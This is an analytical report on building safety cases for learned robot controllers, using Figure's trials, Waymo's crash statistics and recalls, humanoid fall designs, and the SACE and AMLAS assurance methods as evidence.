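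It is less clear what Figure counted as a failure. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that Adcock claimed "zero failures" after the first day, but techAU noted that viewers could see robots misjudge a grip or drop a plastic bag. According to Fox News, the company said that a robot could reset itself when it got stuck, and could leave for maintenance while another took its place. With these abilities, the work can continue even when individual robots fail. Live in the Future points out that no outside party had audited the results, and that viewers could not see how many resets occurred or tell a failure from a successful recovery.

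An employee once stepped within a robot's reach to put a name label on it while it was sorting. techAU took this as a sign of Figure's confidence in its safety systems, and it may have been. But it is very weak evidence of safety, because one approach without an injury is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an injury rate of up to 95% per approach. A few thousand planned approaches, with a dummy in place of the employee, would support a much stronger claim.

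The run supports a limited claim about durability, that the robots' hands and arms can do this job for days without breaking down. It could also give good estimates of how often common errors occur. If the robots dropped one parcel in 1,000, the video would show about 250 drops, enough to measure the rate to within about 12%. techAU reported that the engineers had decided to continue until the operation failed. If they had done so, they would have learned which part or piece of software fails first, which is usually the most valuable result of a test to failure.

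### Varied training and predicted failures

These trials also provide good evidence that varied training makes controllers more robust. Toyota's trials compared controllers that had learned many tasks and then specialised with controllers trained on a single task. In simulation, on 16 tasks included in the general training, the specialised controllers were clearly better on 3 in ordinary conditions and on 10 in changed conditions. On tasks new to them, performance after a little further training rose steadily with the amount and variety of the earlier data. The jump from 8.3% to 56% in Figure's home trial, where the rest of the training was held constant, also supports this.

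Broader training data help with distribution shift by making many unfamiliar situations familiar, which lowers the failure rate. But they don't reveal which situations remain unfamiliar. The remaining failures are rarer, so engineers need longer trials to find them, as when debugging ordinary software.

RoboART, a method from Majumdar and colleagues, can predict some of a controller's weaknesses without running the robot. It starts with pictures that the robot's cameras took in normal conditions. An image-editing model alters them, for instance by adding a person or turning the light blue, and a second model discards edits that went wrong. The researchers then run the controller on each edited picture and measure how far its internal representation of that picture lies from its representations of normal pictures. They set a threshold so that the share of normal pictures beyond it matches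 the controller's failure rate in normal conditions, about 35%. If 90% of the pictures with a changed table height lie beyond the threshold, the predicted success rate at that height is 10%.

The predictions were compared with more than 500 physical runs covering two controllers and twelve changes. The average error was 10 percentage points for one controller and 19 for the other. The predicted order of the changes, from most to least harmful, was close to the measured order. Part of the error probably came from the measurements, since a success rate near 50% measured over 20 runs is uncertain by about 22 percentage points either way.

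With an error of ten points, the method cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a million. It is more useful for choosing which conditions to test physically. A robot maker could screen hundreds of changes, then stage the worst dozen. People still have to think of each change, so the method would find the pallet wrap only if someone had listed it. It also misses anything the cameras cannot see, such as a box being heavier than it looks. Because the researchers edited only the first picture of each attempt, the method cannot cover the unfamiliar positions the robot gets into through its own mistakes.

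### Comparison with hand-written software

Hand-written programs have several of the same weaknesses. A program with a counter overflow or leap-day bug passes easy and hard tests alike until the counter overflows or the leap day arrives. The software that failed on Ariane 5 had worked on Ariane 4. Rejecting learned controllers because their failures don't track increasing load would mean rejecting much ordinary software too.

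The main difference between hand-written and learned controllers is how much engineers can find out without testing. If a written rule slows the robot within two metres of a person, a reviewer can see from the code that 1.2 and 1.3 metres are treated the same, so a few tests on each side of the limit cover the whole range. This is harder in a large program, and the reviewer may miss errors. In a network with millions of weights, engineers usually have no comparable way to tell which situations the controller treats alike, so a successful run provides little evidence about any but very similar situations.

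A controller can also combine learned and conventional software. Majumdar and colleagues tested one controller in which a network selected a point for the arm to reach, a conventional planner computed the path, and the network controlled the finer movements. In their other controller, the network directed the whole movement. The mixed controller performed better under blue light and when the table height changed, though it still failed far more often than usual at the changed height.

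## What field records show

Figure's longest published trials lasted about 200 hours each, but Waymo's taxis, which also use a learned system, have carried passengers for years. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo must report crashes and safety recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, so outsiders can check much of its record.

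### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes, as a number and as a percentage, how many fewer crashes its cars had than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The crash counts below are calculated from those two figures. The intervals are calculated from the counts, as if the human crash rate were known exactly.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
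|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These reductions are large, and chance cannot explain them. The figure for serious injuries is the least certain because it depends on about three crashes. Waymo takes injury severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

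Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles.

The reduction also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with 93 for human drivers, and had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. Waymo counts all crashes regardless of fault, so these figures don't show how often another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

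The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault had a mechanical cause rather than a software one. A front wheel came off a car in Austin, and the passenger suffered a minor injury. Addressing that kind of failure takes durability tests on the wheel and its mounting, even if the software has made good driving decisions for millions of miles.

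### The choice of comparison group

The reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo compares itself with. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, while human drivers had 6.71 and 1.95. The reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, although Waymo's rate was lower in Phoenix.

Human crash rates differ widely elsewhere too. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) quotes Waymo research in which drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, therefore wants assessors to use comparisons specific to the place and time of day instead of national averages. Waymo uses crash records from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts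 where its cars drive most. It does not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on present traffic, and that nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study of insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the study doesn't show how much of it comes from impaired drivers.

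Another possible weakness is the correction for human crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, based on an NHTSA estimate. Without the correction, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those two reductions look smaller than they are.

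Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%. This answers the objection well, at least for crashes that severe.

Some comparisons that look unfavourable to Waymo are wrong because they count crashes for human drivers but vehicles in crashes for Waymo. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 vehicles per million miles were in such a crash, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first makes the human rate look over 40% lower than it is.

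Waymo's own researchers designed the comparison, but scientific journals have published the method, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The narrow scope of the data is a more serious limitation. In *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The human crash rates exclude freeways because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare. Waymo's total includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, so it would omit a crash in which another driver swerved to avoid a Waymo and hit a lamp post. Police data also leave out human-driven cars that were not touched.

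The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software. The total was just over 220 million in March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in the next three months. Human drivers would have had about eleven serious crashes over that distance, while Waymo, at its average rate, would have about one every six months. A quarter without a serious crash would therefore be good evidence that the current software is safer than human drivers, but poor evidence that an update had not doubled Waymo's rate of serious crashes, because a doubled rate would still leave a 33% chance of having none that quarter. A doubling of the more common injury crashes, from about 34 a quarter to 67, would be obvious.

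### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. Employees and their guests had been taking them for more than a year, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025). The company had also tested the cars on closed courses and in simulation, staging rare events such as speeding motorcycles and cars flipping over. It knew construction was a hazard. At a press event before the launch, Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director, said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

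The first incidents in Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), happened in Phoenix in April 2026. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. A passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up among the construction signs and police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

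Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars. It attributed the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The filing lists the defect in 100% of the cars, as expected when they all run the same software.

Between 16 and 29 June, every car received an update that improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it might be in such a zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. According to the filing, cars first returned to freeways on 25 June, but press reports, including *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026), date the wider return to the end of July.

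The failures recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight cases of cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software that day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes closed with cones.

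On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but its surface-street service continues. The ban will last until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo must provide evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

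Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and the second concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. The second follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished updating the cars for that problem on 6 November. At the end of the month it was still working on a remedy for the freeway problem, and freeway rides remained suspended.

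*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) quotes Waymo describing the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". They may well be rare per mile, but they keep happening in the same kind of place. The recurrence shows that the June update did not remove the failure mode, but not whether it made such failures less frequent. The filings list 13 entries in the six months from the launch to 18 May, or one every two weeks, and 11 in the three and a half months after the return in late July, or one every nine days. But the fleet had grown, and Waymo had added freeway service in Miami and Austin. Nobody outside the company can calculate the failure rate for either period without the number of freeway miles or, better still, the number of closures the cars encountered.

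The cars also failed in fewer separate situations than the counts suggest. The 13 early entries come from only three days. Since the cars run identical software, the seven entries from 18 May could amount to little more than one independent failure.

### School buses and flooded roads

An earlier recall involved a fault that an update had introduced. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. The software had long contained a feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, it sometimes classified a car waiting at a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved.

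The old feature and the new prediction method were dangerous only in combination, so years of driving with the old feature had not revealed the problem. Waymo noticed the first known case on 22 September through its own monitoring and updated all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

School officials in Austin kept their own list of 19 violations in the city, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In one, a student was still in the road, and at least five happened after Waymo told the officials it had fixed the software. The officials had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses. Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would do so.

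In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the date of the fix. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that investigators will also look for the causes of the later incidents. The fix could still have greatly reduced the rate of incidents, though it was not a complete repair. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and a year had passed since, although schools were closed for part of it. At an unchanged rate, there would be several times as many incidents after the fix as before. The later incidents may also have a different cause that the update never addressed, which would make them a separate failure mode even though a bus driver would see the same behaviour.

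The recall over flooded roads shows a different weakness, in how the car made decisions. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo met deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and still drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It had perceived the road well enough, so a test that scored only water detection would have counted this as a success.

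Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and, as an interim remedy, changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from high-speed roads that might flood. Restricting where a machine works is quicker than retraining it and has a more predictable effect, but the company must know in advance where the hazard will be. Waymo imposed these restrictions on 20 April, but CBS News reports that the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

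### A low injury rate and a recurring failure

Waymo can have a low injury rate and still repeatedly enter closed lanes, because the entries are rare and most of them harm nobody. Waymo knew of no collision or injury in the 11 autumn cases. If entries are independent, 11 harmless ones are still consistent with an injury in up to 24% of entries, by the exact version of the rule of three (95% confidence).

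If one in ten entries into closed lanes caused an injury crash, the autumn rate of 11 entries in 40 days would mean about 100 entries and ten injury crashes a year. At roughly its current pace of 200 million miles a year, the fleet would have about 134 other injury crashes, compared with about 755 for human drivers. Even if Waymo included freeways in the comparison, the additional ten would lower the overall reduction only from 82% to 81%, which is too small a change to reveal the problem.

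If all ten crashes caused serious injuries, which is plausible when cars drive at speed among people on foot, serious crashes would rise from about 2 a year to 12. The reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 95% to about 71%. Waymo would still compare well, but road workers would bear most of the added risk. A per-mile average hides this because it counts an injury to a worker the same as an injury to a passenger who chose the ride.

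The two kinds of evidence therefore bear on different claims in a safety case. The crash comparison strongly supports the claim that Waymo's service has caused less injury than human drivers would have on surface streets in five metropolitan areas. That service includes restrictions on weather and roads, and remote staff who help the cars, so the record does not apply to the same software without them. The closed-lane cases contradict a narrower claim, that the cars recognise closed lanes and stay out of them. Safe miles elsewhere cannot support that claim, however many there are, so it needs its own evidence, such as several thousand varied encounters with closures, on a test track or with a trained driver at the wheel.

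Waymo decides whether a software release is safe enough before releasing it, based on its own safety framework and safety case rather than its crash comparison. It then uses field data to check whether that process worked. By that standard, the process worked well for ordinary city driving but failed at least twice for freeway closures.

The warehouse robot's maker could face the same situation. Its robots might meet the target of one injury per million hours across all sites, but sometimes walk into aisles that technicians have taped off to repair shelves. So few technicians do this work that the fleet's average would barely change even if the robots put them at many times the intended risk. The maker would have to count entries into taped-off aisles separately and divide them by the number of times a robot reached the tape.

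### Reporting duties and near misses

Waymo's crash record is unusually complete because a federal NHTSA order requires companies that operate automated cars to report crashes, including many with only minor damage. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely report such minor collisions, so comparing all reported crashes would make robotaxis look much worse than they are. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags.

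A crash count also means little without the distance driven. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

Small changes in the reporting form can weaken the data too. NHTSA removed the postcode field in June 2025 and restored it that September. Waymo's downloadable crash list therefore has no postcodes for the months in between, which leaves outside researchers with less data for comparing crash rates by district.

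The order's main gap is that it covers only crashes, and most of the closed-lane and school-bus cases didn't involve one. These cases became public through passengers' videos, police, school officials and eventually the recall filings. Companies must file a recall once they decide a safety defect exists, and by then they have usually seen several cases. An assessor who relied on crash reports alone would have missed all 11 entries in the autumn.

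Such near misses are valuable because they are far more common than injuries and can reveal a failure mode before anyone is hurt. They are harder to count, since someone has to define them and then look for them. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, and its engineers found the first school-bus case without being alerted by a police citation. But a car that fails to recognise a closure may not record that it has entered one. Reports from outsiders are a useful check because a bus driver can notice a car passing the bus without relying on the car's software.

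### Humanoid and warehouse robots

No humanoid or warehouse robot has a comparable public record. Outsiders learn about accidents with humanoids mainly from videos and court documents. In a video from a festival in China in February 2025, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree lurches towards spectators behind a barrier before handlers pull it back. In another, from May 2025, a Unitree robot hanging from a small crane suddenly thrashes its arms and legs while two men stand nearby.

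In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company. He alleged that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had fired him for poor performance.

These incidents show that the machines can move violently without warning, which is enough to put the hazard in a safety case, but they don't show how often it happens. Ten blows to people in a year would be one per 1,000 hours if the robots had worked a total of 10,000 hours, and one per million hours if they had worked ten million. The first rate would be alarming, while the second would equal the warehouse robot's target even if every blow caused an injury. Videos are also a poor sample of accidents, because people share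 the spectacular ones and companies rarely publish recordings from their own laboratories.

A maker's statement that it knows of no serious injuries has the same problem. Suppose that 100 robots have worked for a year without a known serious injury. If each worked 20 hours a day, the fleet has 730,000 hours, and the upper bound on the rate is about four serious injuries per million hours. If each spent an hour a day giving demonstrations, the bound is 82 per million hours. If the robots worked behind a fence, their hours provide almost no evidence about injuries to people beside them. Readers can't judge how much evidence the statement provides unless they know how many hours the robots worked and whether people were beside them.

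A manufacturer's field records include only the failures it learns about. Waymo owns every car in its recalls and collects data from all of them, but a company that sells its robots may never hear that one knocked a worker over, especially if the customer restarted it and carried on. In the United States, the employer must report a workplace death to the authorities within eight hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24. Employers do not have to report every bruise or near miss, or how many hours the robot had worked before the accident.

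A maker could close much of this gap by using its sales contracts to require customers to share each robot's operating hours, software version, falls and emergency stops, and to report any contact with a person. Customers should record hours near people separately, since only those hours expose anyone to injury. If the maker published the robots' operating hours and how often a person had to step in for safety, assessors could calculate an intervention rate long before there were enough injuries to estimate an injury rate.

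## How the evidence combines in one safety case

The warehouse robot's maker must show how its test reports, simulations and field records support one claim, that the robot injures people no more than once per million operating hours in its customers' warehouses. An outline safety case can split this claim into four: the hardware is strong and lasts long enough, the safety functions work, the learned controller seldom makes dangerous errors, and the robot operates only in the conditions the maker intended.

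The maker can also split the target of 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour by cause. For example, it might allow 5 × 10⁻⁷ for controller errors that the safety functions miss, 2 × 10⁻⁷ for broken parts, 2 × 10⁻⁷ for falls caused by stopping, and 1 × 10⁻⁷ for work outside the intended conditions.

| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints and frame last until replacement | Breaking and endurance tests on production parts; loads recorded in trials | A software update that raises the loads; a bad batch of castings | Customers' robots meet similar loads |
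| The emergency stop works on demand | Thousands of stops from varied speeds, postures and floors | A stop that fails during a stumble | Real demands resemble the staged ones |
| Force and speed limits make contact harmless | Blows to an instrumented dummy | Injury from a dropped box or a fall, which the limits do not control | The limits suit everyone on site |
| Person detection notices anyone within reach | Trials with dummies in varied postures, clothing and light | A posture or material missing from the trials | The list of variations is complete |
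| Controlled collapse keeps falls away from people | Staged falls beside dummies, with motors or power failing | A fall too fast for the robot to control | Real faults leave the robot enough power to respond |
| The controller makes at most one dangerous error in 1,000 hours | Trials at many sites; simulation corrected by physical trials | A situation common in the field but absent from the trials | Reviewers recognise every dangerous error |
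| The robot stays within its intended conditions | Site surveys; tests of whether it notices a wet floor or poor light | An unmarked hazard, such as a taped-off aisle | Customers report changes to the site |

### How a separate safety function reduces testing

A dangerous error is an action by the controller that could injure someone unless something intervenes. Without safety functions, the maker would have to show that the controller makes no more than one in a million hours, which takes three million hours without any. Suppose instead that the controller makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, and that a separate safety function misses one such error in 1,000. If every missed error injures someone, then

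injuries per hour = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a dangerous error would support the figure for the controller, and ten prototypes could complete them in 15 days. The earlier run of 3,000 stops would support the figure for the safety function. The two tests together would take roughly a thousandth of the time the controller would need to meet the target on its own. However, these figures use up the whole target. To stay within its allowance of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the maker would need 6,000 successful stops, which would support a miss rate of one in 2,000.

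Most of the saving in test hours depends on assuming that the safety function misses genuine errors no more often than staged ones. The multiplication is correct only if this is true. A controller that makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours makes about three in 3,000 hours, so engineers have to stage nearly all the situations in which they test the safety function. Collecting 3,000 genuine errors would take three million hours, which is the testing the maker wanted to avoid. Engineers can make the assumption more plausible by recreating errors recorded in trials and simulation instead of inventing convenient ones.

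### Shared sensors and dangerous stops

Suppose the controller and the person detector use the same camera. Low sun through a loading door blinds it, and the controller walks the robot towards a worker whom the detector cannot see either. If 1% of the controller's dangerous errors happen this way, and the safety function misses all of them, then

injuries per hour = 1/1,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

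This is 11 times the target. Even if a shared cause caused only one in 1,000 dangerous errors, the injury rate would double. Engineers would not find the problem through staged stops under uniform lighting, no matter how many they ran.

A separate camera would remove this cause but might leave others. Two networks trained on the same pictures may both fail to detect a crouching worker, and two computers may depend on one battery. Some designs deliberately link the two systems. Mint quotes Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia as saying that "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". If the safety system receives data on what the controller is doing, the robot can slow down where it would otherwise have to stop. But its maker then has to show that a fault in one system can't disable the other.

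*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) outlines a safety case that avoids most of these links. Its hypothetical robot floats on a pond that holds spent nuclear fuel and uses learned software to recognise obstacles. When whiskers around the hull touch something, they press switches that cut power to the propellers. The safety claim rests on the whiskers, which are simple enough to analyse fully, and Anderson and Dennis consider it infeasible to rest such a claim on the learned software. They still want the main software to avoid most collisions, because frequent stops would wear out the switches and tempt operators to disable them.

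Anderson and Dennis also sketch a gentler design that steers away from obstacles. Either the learned software or an independent sensor can trigger the manoeuvre. A program of explicit rules chooses the manoeuvre, and engineers could check that program mathematically. They think the tools for this design are not yet mature enough.

Anderson and Dennis define a guard as separate from the robot's own controls, sensors and motors. But a two-legged robot needs its leg motors to stop safely because it falls over without power, unlike a boat, which stays afloat without its propellers.

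Stopping can injure people even when the controller has made no error. Suppose the person detector stops the robot once every ten hours, mostly for workers who are merely passing. If one stop in 1,000 ends in a fall, and one such fall in 20 injures someone, the rate is

0.1 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour

or five times the whole target. People are likely to be within reach, since their presence triggered the stop. To stay within the allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁷, no more than one stop in 25,000 may end in a fall. Showing this would take 75,000 stops without a fall, or 2,500 hours at two minutes each. The maker could reduce the burden by having the robot slow down or step aside before it needs to stop.

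### Designs for safer stops and falls

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company added a safety controller outside its two-legged warehouse robot, Digit, but the robot fell whenever it lost communication with the controller. The company then put a safety computer on board and added a "category 1" stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling.

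Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety computer is rated performance level d, a machinery safety grade that sets the same limit on dangerous failures as SIL 2. The rating does not show that a camera will detect a crouching worker, and Agility has kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

The company designed Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, to work without them. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that a separate safety controller makes the robot walk around a person, stop or sit down if someone comes too close. In Tangermann (2026), *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

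Sitting down makes physical sense because it leaves the robot much less height to fall. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, and a fall that lowered its centre of mass by 0.8 metres would release about 1,000 joules, as much as a 5 kg box dropped from 20 metres. Limits on motor force can't prevent this, because the energy comes from gravity. An assessor would want to know how long the robot takes to sit, how often it topples on the way down, and whether it can sit with a failed knee.

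Mint reports that the German company Neura Robotics built its 176-pound robot to try to recover its balance after a fault and, if that fails, to collapse onto itself. The California company Dexmate mounts its robot's arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery, which keeps the center of gravity low. If a wheeled robot can do the job, removing the fall hazard is easier to defend than showing that falls are safe.

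Research on falling has concentrated on protecting the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a learned program that takes over once a fall becomes unavoidable and turns the robot to protect its fragile parts. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a robot that went limp had higher accelerations and joint forces than one using the active methods. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that a robot with soft protectors survived more than thirty falls in a row, with median impact pressure 42% lower.

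Padding may also soften a blow to a person, and a robot that survives its falls makes it affordable to run many fall tests. But a movement that protects the robot's head could swing an arm into a bystander. A learned falling program also needs the same kind of evidence as the learned walking program, so it makes a poor independent safeguard.

### The standard for robots that must balance

Existing standards do not cover balancing robots in factories and warehouses. BSI, the British standards body, says the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, and the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of a robot moving around. The standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

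ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright and could topple without power. It applies to workplaces with restricted public access, and does not cover homes or robots that a person steers remotely the whole time. A separate Part 2 will cover installing the robots for particular applications.

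The text is a committee draft under review. ISO's member countries will vote on it later, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. In February 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. Carole Franklin, head of standards development at the American trade association A3, told a conference that the group aimed to publish around May 2028.

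Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027, according to techAU, so customers may have to judge it before the standard exists. Agility is helping to write the standard, which brings in useful experience but also gives the company an interest in requirements its own design can meet.

### Test evidence in SACE and AMLAS

SACE, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, is a general method for building such a case in eight stages. Developers describe where and how the robot will work, identify hazardous scenarios, set rules for operating safely, and turn them into safety requirements. They then check the design against these requirements, deal with component failures that could be hazardous, and plan for times when the robot is outside its intended conditions. Finally, they gather evidence that the robot meets its requirements.

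The seventh stage needs easily forgotten tests to show that the robot can detect when it leaves its intended conditions, make that transition safely, and behave in a low-risk way outside them. For example, a warehouse robot on a wet ramp may be safer walking to level ground than stopping.

Hawkins and colleagues revised the last stage in July 2026. In their version, developers first choose a strategy that combines tests, simulation and mathematical proof, and explain how these work together. They then write a plan that sets the required result for each test, and justify how well it covers the requirements, surroundings, scenarios and rare but dangerous events. After running the tests, they record who did what, what went wrong, and how they fixed it.

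Finally, developers argue that the robot passed, that the tests were sufficient, and that the testing was trustworthy. For the testing to be trustworthy, the test robot and test site must represent the real ones. Three thousand successful stops in front of a standing dummy would support the claim that the robot passed, but the tests would be insufficient if none used a crouching dummy. SACE doesn't specify how many tests are enough, so developers also need statistical methods.

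Fennec Engineering's *Things that never happen keep happening* (2026) describes such a plan for Amazon's warehouse robot Proteus. The certification company TÜV Rheinland approved the plan in advance, and it included separate tests of how the robot detects people and obstacles. Engineers placed standard test objects around the robot, moved them into its path, and varied the lighting and the dirt on its sensors. Because they held the objects by hand, the sensors could also detect the engineer. Fennec sells the automated equipment that replaced this manual method, so its praise for the results needs some caution, but the method's flaw is real. After each update, engineers repeat the affected tests.

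AMLAS is a companion method for a single learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the machine and its safety requirements, data, training, verification and integration. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply it to a car's stop-sign detector. One requirement is that the detector recognise a stop sign in 95% of camera frames taken within 80 metres of it. Fog or a branch can hide the same sign in every frame, so the 95% rate alone is weak evidence of how often the car misses a sign altogether. If errors in successive frames were independent, the car would miss a sign ten frames in a row about once in 10 trillion cases, but a shared cause such as fog makes such a run more likely.

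AMLAS requires performance to hold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage. Developers use one set of data to build the network and another to choose among versions. They keep a third set, for verification, separate from development, and the people who collect it look for realistic cases likely to cause errors. Paterson and colleagues suggest increasing the fog until the detector fails its requirement, then comparing that level with the fog expected on the road. This resembles a test to failure, and it works if the detector gets steadily worse as the fog thickens.

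*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones.

| Test | Trials | Reached goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
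|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Independent test, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Independent test, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The controller passed the general tests and failed when it started near the obstacle. The developers had not seen the plan for the independent tests, so they could not tune the vehicle to pass them. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should revise their training and test plans.

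Establishing a pass also requires statistics. With 250 trials, the 57.6% has a margin of error of about six points, so the true rate near obstacles could be 60% or higher. The general tests do not establish that the overall rate is above 60% either. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, so an average of 15.5 steps does not rule out many missions exceeding 20.

### Recording reasons for doubt

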